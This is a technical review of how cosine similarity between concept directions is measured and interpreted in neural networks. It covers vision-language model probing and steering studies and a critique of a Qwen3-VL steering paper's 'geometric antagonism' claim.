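The average cosine similarity between pairs of class directions is −1 for two classes, −0.5 for three, −0.33 for four and −0.2 for six. Abrahao proves this and calls it an accounting identity because it holds for any centred vectors of equal length, whatever the network has learned. The identity also invalidated some of the evidence in an earlier version of Abrahao's paper.

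Subtracting the mean can make the cosine between orthogonal concept directions negative. For example, suppose a model represents four colours in the orthogonal directions (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Their mean is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). After centring, the first two colours are (¾, −¼, −¼, −¼) and (−¼, ¾, −¼, −¼). Their dot product is −¼ and each has a squared length of ¾, so their cosine is now about −0.33, compared with 0 before centring.

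Directions can also be centred without explicitly subtracting the overall mean. With classes of equal size, the difference of means between red objects and all others is exactly *K*/(*K* − 1) times the centred centroid of red, so these differences have the same cosines as the centred centroids. This happens because the labels are mutually exclusive, so every blue example counts as "not red" and every red example as "not blue". Zhou compared averages of SAE directions, not centred class means, so the match with the four-class value does not by itself explain the Qwen3-VL result.

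The identity fixes only the average cosine, so the individual values are the informative ones. For example, six centred vectors could form three pairs of exact opposites, with each pair at right angles to the other two. Three of the fifteen cosines would then be −1 and the other twelve 0, which again averages −0.2. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that when image classifiers keep training after reaching zero training error, their centred class means become equally long and the cosine of every pair approaches −1/(*K* − 1). Equal lengths alone would only have forced the average to be near this value.

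A similar identity applies to two separate concepts. If a researcher centres a set of colour vectors and, separately, a set of shape vectors, each set sums to zero. The average dot product between colour and shape vectors is then exactly 0, however strongly particular pairs overlap. An average cosine near 0 is therefore weak evidence that colour and shape are orthogonal. The average absolute cosine is more informative.

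### A shared mean pushes cosines up

Leaving the mean in place has the opposite effect. Suppose two activations are *m* + *a* and *m* + *b*, where *m* is the shared mean and the deviations *a* and *b* are equally long and orthogonal to *m* and to each other. The dot product is ‖*m*‖², so

cosine = ‖*m*‖² / (‖*m*‖² + ‖*a*‖²)

This cosine gets closer to 1 as the mean gets longer relative to the deviations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports both lengths for the average activation of each token type in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A typical deviation is about 0.8 times as long as the mean in the early and middle layers, and about 0.3 times as long in the last layer. For tokens with nothing in common except the mean, the formula gives cosines of 0.61 and 0.92.

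Vision models show the same bias. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) grouped activations into clusters and measured the average cosine between cluster centroids. Centring reduced it from 0.362 to 0.002 in Pythia-160m, a small language model, and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the vision model DINOv2. The centred values are consistent with centroids spread evenly in all directions, as the paper says, but an uneven spread could give the same average. Centring can bring the average close to −1/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of centroids, and this is close to 0 when *K* is large. *IsoScore* (2021) had already warned that centring makes the average cosine look like evidence of an even spread, whatever the shape of the data.

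Instead of centring the activations, *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) compares a cosine with the average for random pairs of activations. A cosine of 0.95 between the same word's representations in two contexts suggests that they depend little on context only if the average for random pairs of words is much lower. If random pairs of words average 0.99, the two uses of the word are less alike than unrelated words typically are.

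In multimodal models, image and text activations have different means, so cosine similarity depends on which mean one subtracts. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that generate both text and images with the same weights. In one of these models, UniAR, random activations had an average cosine of 0.75 within text, 0.74 within images and 0.65 between text and images. After they scaled all activations to the same length and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean, these averages became 0.17, 0.16 and −0.17.

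This symmetry arises because subtracting the midpoint makes the two means *m* and −*m*, so the average dot product is ‖*m*‖² within a modality and −‖*m*‖² between modalities. Even the average activations for happy images and happy sentences had a cosine of −0.34, but the vector from sad to happy in images had a cosine of 0.47 with the corresponding vector in text. Centring doesn't change the difference between two means within one modality, because the subtracted constant cancels out.

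### Comparing sets of directions

Some studies average a whole set of directions before taking the cosine, which can turn many tiny overlaps into one large number. Suppose each of two sets contains *n* vectors of length 1. Let *w* be the average cosine between different vectors in the same set, and *b* the average cosine between vectors in different sets. The two average vectors then have a cosine of

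*b* / (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*w*)

With *n* = 100, *w* = 0.02 and *b* = −0.01, this is −0.34. Individual vectors from the two sets are almost orthogonal, but their averages are clearly anti-aligned. Averaging shrinks the parts that the vectors in a set do not share and leaves the small part that they do. The cosine of −0.34 applies when a whole set is added at once, but it would be misleading as a description of the individual features.

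### Do the angles belong to the model?

All these calculations use the ordinary dot product, but there are alternatives, such as the causal inner product. Yao and colleagues argue that the choice of inner product is part of a researcher's claim. Their proposal uses a group action. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as all rotations of a space, and its action is the rule for how each transformation changes a given kind of object. They propose that researchers state which transformations they regard as changing only the description of the space, and that their conclusions hold both before and after any of these transformations.

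Steering vectors and probe weights respond differently to a change of coordinates, as the earlier example of doubling one coordinate showed. If an invertible matrix *A* turns every activation *h* into *Ah*, a steering vector *v* becomes *Av* and a readout direction *w* becomes *A*⁻ᵀ*w*. These rules agree and all cosines stay the same if *A* is a rotation, but the rules differ and cosines generally change if *A* stretches some axes more than others. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning readout directions into steering vectors is consistent under every invertible *A*, except the useless one that turns them all into zero. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine therefore assumes an inner product.

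Using readout directions instead of concept directions can reverse the sign of the cosine. In the earlier example of "red" and "round", the concept directions have a cosine of −0.6, but their exact readout directions, (1, 0.75) and (0, 1.25), have a cosine of +0.6. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the concepts are aligned or anti-aligned, even though both calculated correctly.

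At some points in a model where we might read activations, the architecture also allows us to change the weights in a way that alters the cosine between two concept directions without changing any output. A cosine measured there is a property of the particular set of weights, not of the function the model computes.

In standard attention, each token has a query *q* and a key *k*, and the dot product *q* · *k* determines how much one token draws on another. We can multiply all keys by an invertible matrix and all queries by its inverse transpose without changing any of these dot products. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to the token's position, which limits the allowed matrices to those that rotate and rescale certain pairs of coordinates separately. These matrices can still change the angles between keys. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are orthogonal.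 If we double the first two coordinates of every key and halve those of every query, attention is unchanged, but the cosine similarity of the two keys rises from 0 to 0.6. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting keys according to their cosine similarity, could therefore delete different keys in two models that compute the same function.

Angles are better defined in the residual stream. Before each attention or MLP step, many current transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by its length (up to a constant factor). A rotation doesn't change lengths, so, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains, we can rotate the whole stream and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. Rotations also preserve every cosine. If we stretched one axis instead, adjusting the weights would not compensate in general. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (5, 0)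 both have length 5, but if we double the first coordinate, their lengths become 7.2 and 10. RMSNorm would then divide them by different amounts, and no fixed weight matrix could undo this for all inputs.

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so cosines measured just after this step are less well defined than those in the residual stream itself. LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the activation's entries. According to *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), this singles out one direction and rules out arbitrary rotations, although one can rewrite such a model in an equivalent form with RMSNorm. More importantly, a well-defined angle need not be meaningful, because later layers may respond strongly to a small component of a direction and ignore a large one.

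Representations can be transformed most freely without changing a model's outputs where only a linear step follows. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible matrix just before the final linear layer of two small image classifiers and adjusted that layer to cancel its effect. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between the representations of two images changed by 0.13 on average in a classifier of handwritten digits and by 0.05 in one of everyday objects. This supports the earlier argument about the last layer of a language model, but it does not show that angles in the residual stream are arbitrary.

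Training can also determine the angles. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved that cosines between the learned vectors of some simple linear models are arbitrary. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that this problem disappears if the vectors have length 1 during training. CLIP meets this condition, and its training objective uses the cosines between image and caption vectors. Stretching its shared space would change those cosines and therefore the model's behaviour, so the angles between CLIP's final vectors are less arbitrary than those between attention keys.

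Comparisons across layers are more contentious. The work on chain-of-thought faithfulness treated the layers of Gemma-3 12B, a Google language model, as one shared space and found cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 between three steering vectors from different layers. Yao and colleagues object that two spaces with the same number of dimensions are not necessarily the same space. Their objection is weaker for the residual stream than for most other parts of the model, because *ARO* (2026) shows that a rotation preserves the model's outputs only if it is the same in all layers, and such a rotation leaves cosines between layers unchanged. Still, the later layer may use the direction differently from the earlier one.

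Yao and colleagues accept that a cosine that depends on the weights is a real property of the trained model. It may matter to someone who wants to steer that model. Researchers would have to show that it recurs in other training runs to generalise it.

### A high cosine does not guarantee the same effect

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) gives a clear example from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. A vector that captured the effect of fine-tuning raised the rate at which the model gave in to a cue in the prompt from 0.18 to almost 0.9. A second vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the first but raised the rate only to 0.28. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.7, about half of each one's squared length is orthogonal to the other, and the cosine does not measure what that half does.

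### What to report with a cosine

A reader needs the following information to interpret a reported cosine:

- **How the researcher extracted both directions.** Agreement between methods is reassuring. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), for example, found the same pattern of cosines among colour-shape combinations with every extraction method it tried.
- **Which mean the researcher subtracted, and over how many classes.** With this the reader can work out −1/(*K* − 1) and see how much of a negative value it accounts for.
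- **The layer, the token positions and the exact reading point.** "Layer 20" could mean the residual stream, the output of RMSNorm or the keys of one attention head.
- **The inner product.** It is worth repeating the calculation after whitening. If the sign changes, the claim that two concepts are anti-aligned holds only for one way of measuring angles.
- **A matched baseline.** The most useful one applies the same extraction method to unrelated concepts at the same layer. Once the activations are stored, this takes only simple linear algebra and no further runs of the model.
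- **All pairwise cosines, and how stable the vectors are.** Zeng and colleagues extracted each steering vector twice, from random halves of the data. Most pairs of halves had a cosine of at least 0.91, but some image vectors reached only 0.45 to 0.84. Independent noise in two vectors pulls their cosine towards 0, so a small value between unstable vectors is poor evidence of orthogonality.

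## Do vision-language models represent visual concepts as single directions?

The angle between "red" and "round" means little unless a model represents each concept as a single direction. It is less certain that models do this for images than for text. The word "three" looks the same wherever it occurs, but three dots, three raised fingers and a handwritten 3 have almost nothing in common as pixels, so a model could represent each of them differently.

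### Three tests of linearity

Suppose a model gives a blue square the activation (0, 0), a red square (1, 0) and a blue circle (0, 1). The position of the red circle then decides which of three properties the model's representation of colour has. *Do vision models know that three is three?* distinguishes them as follows:

- **Separability:** a linear probe can tell the values of the concept apart. If the red circle is at (1, 2), the first coordinate still separates red from blue. However, changing blue to red moves the square by (1, 0) and the circle by (1, 1).
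- **Consistent direction:** changing the concept moves the activation in the same direction in every context, though perhaps by different distances. If the red circle is at (2, 1), the circle moves by (2, 0), twice as far as the square but in the same direction.
- **Additivity:** the distance is the same too, so each activation is the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape. This puts the red circle at (1, 1).

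Additivity implies a consistent direction, but a concept can be linearly separable without having either property. Separability corresponds to the measurement form of the linear representation hypothesis, and a consistent direction to the subspace form. Steering experiments test the intervention form.

### Probes can read many visual concepts

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested separability in LLaVA-Next, an open VLM that connects a CLIP image encoder to a language model with 7 billion parameters. They averaged the residual stream over all image tokens at a given layer and trained probes to identify the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. At layers throughout the language model, the probes performed about as well as classifiers trained directly on the output of specialised image models.

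ImageNet photographs differ in many ways at once, so a probe for "sled dog" might partly detect snow. To avoid this problem, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used a driving simulator to create street scenes that differed in only one respect. They trained probes on six small VLMs and tested them on a simulated town that was not in the training data. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, with the object five metres away:

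| Question | Probe, end of vision encoder | Probe, end of language model | Model's own answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 99.8% | 95.7% | 94% | 50% |
| How many pedestrians are there (0 to 4)? | 74.4% | 88.2% | 78.3% | 20% |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | 52.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 50% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 58.0% | 60.5% | 45% | 50% |

The blinker results show how much linearity can depend on the layer. The probes on the vision encoder averaged all image patches, which discards their positions. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, accuracy in Qwen3-VL reached about 86%. The vision encoder therefore holds the information in the layout of the patches. Within one or two middle layers of the language model, the answer becomes readable without this layout.

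The walking direction never becomes linearly readable. For a bicycle, which is larger, probe accuracy fell from 80% at the end of Qwen3-VL's vision encoder to 75% at the end of the language model. Accuracy also fell with distance for every concept. A failed linear probe does not show that a model represents the concept nonlinearly, because the information may be missing.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information either. In InternVL3.5, another of the six models, a probe on the last layer identified the active blinker 99.9% of the time, but the model answered correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, to distinguish it from a perceptual failure, in which the probe fails too.

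The probes learned more than the simulator's appearance, since they also detected pedestrians in real street photographs, with an accuracy of 82 to 98% depending on the model. Counting was less accurate, at 62 to 90%, with Qwen3-VL scoring lowest. The counting test used only 52 photographs.

### Steering with one vector per concept

If a model uses a direction to represent a concept, adding that vector should change how the model describes an image. Rajaram and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-Next with 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, they added the difference of means to every image token. A language model rated the answers for coherence and for how well they matched the target class, and human raters largely agreed.

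The vectors moved the model's answers towards the target class while preserving some of the original scene. For example, steering a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza" made the model describe a picnic. This suggests that one vector can work in different contexts, although the ratings do not show that the change is the same size in each.

Steering worked better in earlier layers, even though probes could read the class throughout the language model, apparently because the later layers no longer depend on the image tokens. Setting all the image tokens to zero after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the answers, because by then the model had moved the relevant information to the text tokens.

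A single steering vector for a class such as "pizza" can also be a combination of many features. Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on LLaVA-Next and approximated the steering vectors with SAE directions. About 20 of these directions together produced most of the steering effect.

Theodoridis and colleagues used their probe weights as steering vectors, after converting them back to the original activation scale. In all six models, steering removed a pedestrian from the description in at least 94% of the usable cases. In Qwen3-VL, it changed one pedestrian into two in 74% of cases and switched the blinker in 97%. A case counted as a success if any of several steering strengths worked, which is a generous criterion. In DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, changing the number of pedestrians worked in only 3 of 38 cases, although probes predicted the number well.

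They conclude from the accuracy of the rest of the description that the concepts are orthogonal to others. This does not follow, because a concept's direction only has to be orthogonal to the readout directions of other concepts, which can differ from those concepts' own directions. The rest of the description also changed in one of their examples, where removing a person turned a stop sign into a yield sign.

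### How closely does steering imitate a real image?

*Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Deng, Ju et al., 2026) compared the effect of a steering vector with the effect of showing the concept. The study covered six models and four kinds of concept: objects, visual styles, emotions and abstract concepts such as justice. Each vector was the difference in mean activations across 100 pairs of images, measured at the last token of the prompt.

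Their faithfulness measure concerns the model's score for the word that names the concept, such as "cat":

ρ = (total rise in score from adding the vector) / (total rise in score from showing the concept)

Both totals run over the same pairs of images, and the vector is added to the images without the concept. A value of 1 means that steering raises the score by as much as real images do. For the two model families with more than one size, the values were:

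| Model | Objects | Styles | Emotions | Abstract concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The other two models scored between 0.78 and 0.93. Deng and colleagues suggest that visual concepts become more linear as models grow. Seven of the eight comparisons fit this, but two model sizes in each of two families are weak evidence for a general trend.

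High faithfulness also doesn't show that the vector reproduces the concept's effect in each picture, because the measure sums the effects across pictures before dividing. Suppose a real cat raises the score by 1 in one picture and by 3 in another, while the vector raises it by 2 in both. Then ρ = 4/4 = 1, even though the vector's effect is wrong in both pictures. The measure also covers only one word, so it would miss any side effects on other concepts.

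Steering changed the models' answers less reliably than the scores. In the larger Qwen3-VL, steering at the best layer introduced the intended object in 65% of answers but the intended abstract concept in only 16%. Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that abstract concepts have no dedicated subspace and emerge from processing across many layers.

Differences in the data could also explain this result. For objects, each image pair consisted of a picture and an edited copy with one thing removed. For styles, each pair showed the same scene in two styles. For abstract concepts, the researchers used separate photographs of opposites, such as peace and war. Photographs of doves and battlefields differ in many ways besides peace, so the vector computed from their average difference may be poor even if the model has a good direction for the concept.

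### Is three always three?

*Do vision models know that three is three?* compares the direction of a concept across very different kinds of image, which none of the experiments above does directly. It covers 46 vision encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, and ten changes, such as two to three, clean to dirty and young to old. For two to three, the images showed dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits or rendered objects.

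Real images rarely come in pairs that differ in only one concept, so the researchers made approximate pairs. Within each kind of image, they matched every "two" with a "three" to minimize the total distance between matched activations. They then computed the cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the average difference of the other pairs. To test whether the direction carried over to another kind of image, they used the average difference from that kind instead. The baseline used random pairs of images.

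Within one kind of image, the cosines exceeded the baseline in 99.1% of tests. Across kinds, they did so in only 52.2%. This overall figure gives more weight to concepts with many kinds of image, and the plain average over the ten concepts is 67%. The differences between concepts are large:

- Dog to horse passed in 99.3% of the comparisons across kinds of image, such as photographs and sketches, and young to old passed in 94.6% across faces and hands.
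- Foggy to sunny passed in 85.5% and bright to dark in 77.2%.
- Clean to dirty passed in 51.8%, two to three in 46.9%, and dry to wet in only 18.3%.

The paper's explanation, which is plausible, is that some concepts share more visual cues across contexts than others. A dog has much the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and wrinkles indicate age on both faces and hands. Dirt on a carpet and dirt in a swimming pool look less alike, so a model can more easily learn them separately.

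Even a small cosine passes this test if it is reliably above the baseline. In one CLIP model, the change from two to three passed for all 12 combinations of source and target, but the cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind of image. Other differences between the matched images, such as handwriting, lower all these values.

We can largely remove this effect by dividing each value across kinds by the value within the target kind. If the differences between matched images have similar lengths, the result approximates the cosine between the two average directions. For dots and rendered objects in CLIP, this gives 0.29/0.72 = 0.40 one way and 0.21/0.51 = 0.41 the other. For dots and fingers, it gives only about 0.15. The estimates for a SigLIP model range from 0.26 to 0.71. Both models therefore represent "one more than two" with several partly related directions,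 not a single direction shared by all four kinds of image.

For all ten concepts, models with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.89. A supervised image classifier, for example, failed 8 of the 12 comparisons that CLIP passed for the concept "two to three". In models with more consistent directions across kinds, a direction from one kind of image also classified images of other kinds more accurately. The correlations do not establish a cause, and the models differ in training data and objectives as well as in quality.

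These measurements come from the final layer of vision encoders. The language model in a VLM could still make the directions more similar, just as it made the side of the blinker readable. Theodoridis and colleagues compared the driving probes' weights for two versions of each concept at the language model's last layer. The weights for counting pedestrians and counting traffic barrels were more alike than the weights for different concepts, which suggests that the two versions share a direction at least partly.

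The probe weights for pedestrians and bicycles had a cosine of at most 0.20 in every model. This is weak evidence of separate directions, because the probes were often wrong and inaccurate probes have noisy weights. InternVL3.5 is more informative because its probes detected pedestrians with 95% accuracy and traffic barrels with nearly 100%. The weights of these two probes were much less similar than in the other models. Theodoridis and colleagues suspect that InternVL3.5 represents which object is present more than whether any object is present. However, probe weights are readout directions, so even in InternVL3.5 the underlying concept directions could be more similar than the weights.

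### Are composites the sum of their parts?

Additivity is the strictest test, and a concept without a consistent direction cannot pass it. The counting results therefore rule out exact additivity across dots, fingers and digits, at least in the vision encoders tested.

Uselis and colleagues showed that additivity holds in part for simpler properties in controlled images in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. According to *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Berasi and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's image vectors are approximately additive after projection onto a tangent space, a flat space that touches a sphere at one point. The projection helps because CLIP's vectors have a fixed length and so lie on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere generally lies off it.

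### An alternative with regions instead of directions

The studies described so far all began with concepts that researchers had chosen. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, instead trained an SAE on DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images alone. The SAE found 32,000 directions in a 768-dimensional space and explained more than 88% of the variation in the activations using at most eight directions per token.

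Fel and colleagues' definition of the LRH requires that concept directions be nearly orthogonal and that only a few concepts be active at once. They compared the SAE's directions with random ones and with the most evenly spread set of 32,000 directions they could compute, in which no cosine exceeded 0.066. Most pairs of SAE directions were close to orthogonal, but many more pairs had large cosines than in either baseline. Directions that mattered for the same task, such as finding the edges of objects, were especially similar.

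Some of these departures are compatible with single directions. The SAE had nearly opposite directions for white and black shirts, and for a person on the left and on the right. Its coefficients cannot be negative, so it needs two directions to represent the two ends of one axis. The SAE also had to build every direction as an average of real activations, which the baselines did not, and this may explain some of the large cosines.

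Fel and colleagues also looked at the patches within single images. Their activations varied smoothly between a few extreme points, even after the researchers had removed information about position. This led them to propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which concepts correspond to landmarks and the regions between them. A token's activation is then a sum of several weighted averages, each from a different group of landmarks. For a mostly brown rabbit, it might be

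*x* = (0.9 *rabbit* + 0.1 *cat*) + (0.7 *brown* + 0.3 *white*)

The weights in each group are never negative and add up to 1. The possible weighted averages of three landmarks fill a triangle, and those of more landmarks fill a shape with more corners. Adding every point of one such shape to every point of another gives their Minkowski sum, which gives the hypothesis its name.

Attention produces sums of this form. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, with weights from a softmax, and the layer adds up their outputs. Fel and colleagues prove that the result lies in a Minkowski sum. However, the proof also applies to an untrained network. In addition, a transformer computes new values for each image, whereas the hypothesis requires landmarks that stay the same across images.

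They also report three pieces of empirical evidence, which they describe as preliminary:

- **Paths between tokens.** Straight lines between two activations soon moved away from real activations, while paths that went from neighbour to neighbour stayed close. This fits the hypothesis less well than it seems to. A Minkowski sum of such shapes contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the lines can leave the data only if real tokens occupy a small part of the sum, for instance because each uses few groups.
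- **Few landmarks per image.** Weighted averages of about ten landmarks rebuilt the tokens of an image at least as well as the SAE did. But these landmarks were specific to the image, while the SAE had to use the same directions for all images.
- **Groups of landmarks.** Landmarks tended to be active together in distinct groups, as the hypothesis predicts. Other structures could produce the same pattern.

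The hypothesis is more compatible with concept directions than it first appears. In the example, changing any animal from fully brown to fully white adds *white* − *brown*, so colour has a consistent direction and is additive. Fel and colleagues do not claim to contradict the LRH.

The main difference is that the regions have limits. Once an activation has reached the landmark for white, adding more of the same vector moves it outside the region where real activations lie. This would explain why strong steering often stops working. When Deng and colleagues added five times the usual vector, steering collapsed in the last layers. But an oversized vector could disrupt a model under either hypothesis, so this result does not decide between them.

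### Which concepts pass which test?

| Concept | Separable? | Consistent direction? | Additive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type or presence of an object | Yes | Usually, though weakly in InternVL3.5 | Not established |
| Age | Yes, in most encoders | Usually, across faces and hands | Not established |
| Colour, shape and size in controlled images | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Number of objects | Mostly | Within one kind of image, but only partly across kinds | Not across kinds |
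| Left or right position | Yes, in the later layers of the language model | Varies between models | Not established |
| Direction an object faces | Poorly | No good evidence | Not established |
| Style, emotion and abstract concepts | Not tested directly | Steering works on average | Not established |

A single direction also cannot represent every value of a concept like hue, because hues form a circle. This is true even if each change from one hue to another is consistent.

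A concept's direction can therefore depend on the kind of image, and so can its angle with another concept's direction. If the direction from two to three differs between images of dots and images of fingers, its cosine with the "red" direction may differ too. Researchers comparing two visual concepts should extract both directions from the same kind of image and check that each is consistent across those images.

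## What does the anti-alignment found in Qwen3-VL show?

In the March 2026 paper that reported the cosine of −0.33, Zhou steered Qwen3-VL with two sets of visual features. Steering with one set slightly improved the model's answers, but steering with both made them worse. The average directions of the two sets were anti-aligned, so Zhou concluded that the sets had cancelled each other out. The loss of accuracy is probably real on some benchmarks, but the paper's numbers do not fit this explanation.

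### The steering experiment

Zhou generated 9,000 synthetic images of shapes on a four-by-four grid, using 12 colours, 15 shapes and two sizes, and set aside 1,500 of them for testing. Each image comes with one of seven types of question: counting, comparing two counts, spatial relations, existence, combinations of attributes, patterns and global properties. For a pattern question, the image includes a panel of nine coloured tiles, one of them hidden, and the model has to name the hidden tile's colour. A global question is about the whole image, for example whether all the objects have the same colour.

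The model was the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, whose language model has 36 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Linear probes on averaged activations identified the question type most accurately at layer 21, where their accuracy was 99.4%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Zhou therefore trained an SAE at this layer, with a dictionary of 32,768 directions and 32 features active at a time.

To find the features specific to one question type, Zhou compared each feature's activation on that type with its activation on the others. If the two differed by at least 1.5 standard deviations, the feature went into the set for that type. The paper focuses on the Pattern set, the Global set and their union.

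The intervention multiplies the activations of all features in a set by a scale *s*. If feature *i* has activation *zᵢ* and direction *dᵢ*, the new activation of the model is

*h*′ = *h* + (*s* − 1) × (sum of *zᵢdᵢ* over the features in the set)

The scale multiplies the features' contribution, so 1 leaves it unchanged and 0 removes it. Zhou's main comparison is between doubling the Pattern set's contribution (a scale of 2.0) and halving the union's (0.5).

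### What happened to the answers

On the synthetic test questions, the Pattern intervention raised accuracy by 0.37 percentage points and the union intervention lowered it by 1.71. Zhou also applied the same SAE and feature sets to four existing benchmarks, using 1,500 questions from each. In NLVR2 and VSR, the model judges whether a statement about photographs is true. In SNLI-VE, it judges whether an image supports a sentence, and in CLEVR it answers questions about computer-generated objects. The table also includes another run on the synthetic questions. "Changed" is the share of answers that differed from the unsteered model's.

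| Benchmark | Accuracy without steering | Pattern at 2.0 | Changed | Union at 0.5 | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 70.6% | +0.22 | 10.4% | −2.33 | 14.4% |
| NLVR2 | 89.5% | +2.54 | 4.8% | −6.29 | 6.7% |
| VSR | 82.8% | +1.37 | 11.5% | −4.53 | 14.2% |
| SNLI-VE | 40.7% | −0.33 | 5.4% | −3.18 | 11.3% |
| CLEVR | 53.2% | +1.53 | 21.5% | −2.68 | 22.4% |

The synthetic results are weak. The Pattern intervention changed about 150 of the 1,500 answers, for a net gain of about six (0.37 points). If each changed answer were equally likely to become right or wrong, chance alone would typically produce a net difference of about 12. The union changed more than 200 answers, for a net loss of about 26 (1.71 points), compared with a typical chance difference of about 15.

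The loss on NLVR2 is much harder to attribute to chance. The union intervention changed about 101 answers and the net loss was about 94, so nearly every change was from right to wrong. The losses on VSR and SNLI-VE are also well beyond what chance would produce. However, something may have gone wrong in Zhou's conversion of SNLI-VE to two options or in the prompt, because the unsteered model scored only 40.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

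Zhou reports that the result also held in several other families of VLM.

A separate test removed the features entirely. The model changed its answer in 57% of cases without the Pattern features and in 77% without the union. Zhou takes this as evidence that the features are necessary for the model's reasoning. However, five of the seven question types seem to have yes-or-no answers, and replacing those answers with coin tosses would change about half of them. The high rates therefore indicate that removing the features severely disrupts the model, but not that the features perform a specific step in its reasoning.

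### Zhou's explanation

When the Pattern features were active in the unsteered model, the Global features were active almost 100% of the time. Yet the average changes that the two sets made to the activation had a cosine of −0.33. Zhou calls this "geometric antagonism" and uses it in a three-step explanation of the loss of accuracy.

In the first step, the two vectors cancel and the useful signal shrinks towards zero. To describe the second step, Zhou writes the activation as *h* = δ + ε, where δ is the signal and ε is noise at right angles to it. Layer normalisation then rescales the activation to a fixed length:

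LN(*h*) = γ(δ + ε) / √(‖δ‖² + ‖ε‖²) + β

Here γ and β are learned constants. As the signal shrinks, the same noise makes up more of the fixed length. Zhou calls this the "noise amplification law" and describes the growth as exponential.

In the third step, noise in the attention scores spreads the model's attention over the whole image, rather than the patches that matter for the question. Zhou hypothesizes that the model then relies on what is likely in language generally and describes objects that are not there. As evidence for this step, Zhou reports that the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, rose by 30% under the union intervention.

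### A cosine of −0.33 is too weak for cancellation

Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of −0.33 have a sum whose squared length is

1 + 1 + 2 × (−0.33) = 1.34

The sum is therefore 1.16 units long, longer than either vector alone. Orthogonal vectors would give 1.41, so the anti-alignment shortens the sum by only 18%. Zhou's diagram shows a union vector shorter than either part, but the sum of two equally long vectors is that short only if their cosine is below −0.5.

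The argument also fails if the vectors have different lengths. The component of each vector orthogonal to the other is √(1 − 0.33²) ≈ 94% as long as the vector itself, and adding the other vector cannot cancel it. The sum is therefore at least 94% as long as the longer vector. Zhou also reports that the union vector is about twice as long as the vector for a single set, so it does not collapse towards zero.

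Even perfect cancellation would not have the predicted effect. In Zhou's own model, the signal after steering is

δ = *h*ₛ + α(*v*_A + *v*_B)

where *h*ₛ is the signal that was there before and *v*_A and *v*_B are the steering vectors. If the two steering vectors cancel exactly, the signal is *h*ₛ and the model runs as if nobody had steered it. To erase the signal, their sum would have to be long and point against *h*ₛ. The angle between *v*_A and *v*_B does not establish that.

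Normalisation also amplifies noise too little to support the argument. It divides signal and noise by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. If the signal has length 8 and the noise length 4, the noise is half as large as the signal both before and after normalisation. Shrinking the signal to 2 doubles the noise in the normalised activation, from 0.45 to 0.89 of the total length. But the noise can never exceed the total, so it levels off instead of growing exponentially.

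Zhou's discussion offers another explanation: the combined vector is so large that it pushes the activation outside the region where real activations lie. This is more plausible, but it requires the vectors to reinforce each other rather than cancel.

### The two interventions differ in more than the number of sets

In the printed formula, the Pattern intervention strengthens its features and the union intervention weakens them. Let *P* and *G* be the total contributions of the Pattern and Global features to the activation. If no feature belongs to both sets, the union's contribution is *U* = *P* + *G*. At a scale of 2.0, the Pattern intervention adds *P*. At 0.5, the union intervention adds

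−½*U* = −½*P* − ½*G*

The experiment therefore compares the effect of strengthening one set with the effect of weakening two sets. It does not test what happens when both sets are strengthened together, although Zhou describes the union result as a failure of joint activation.

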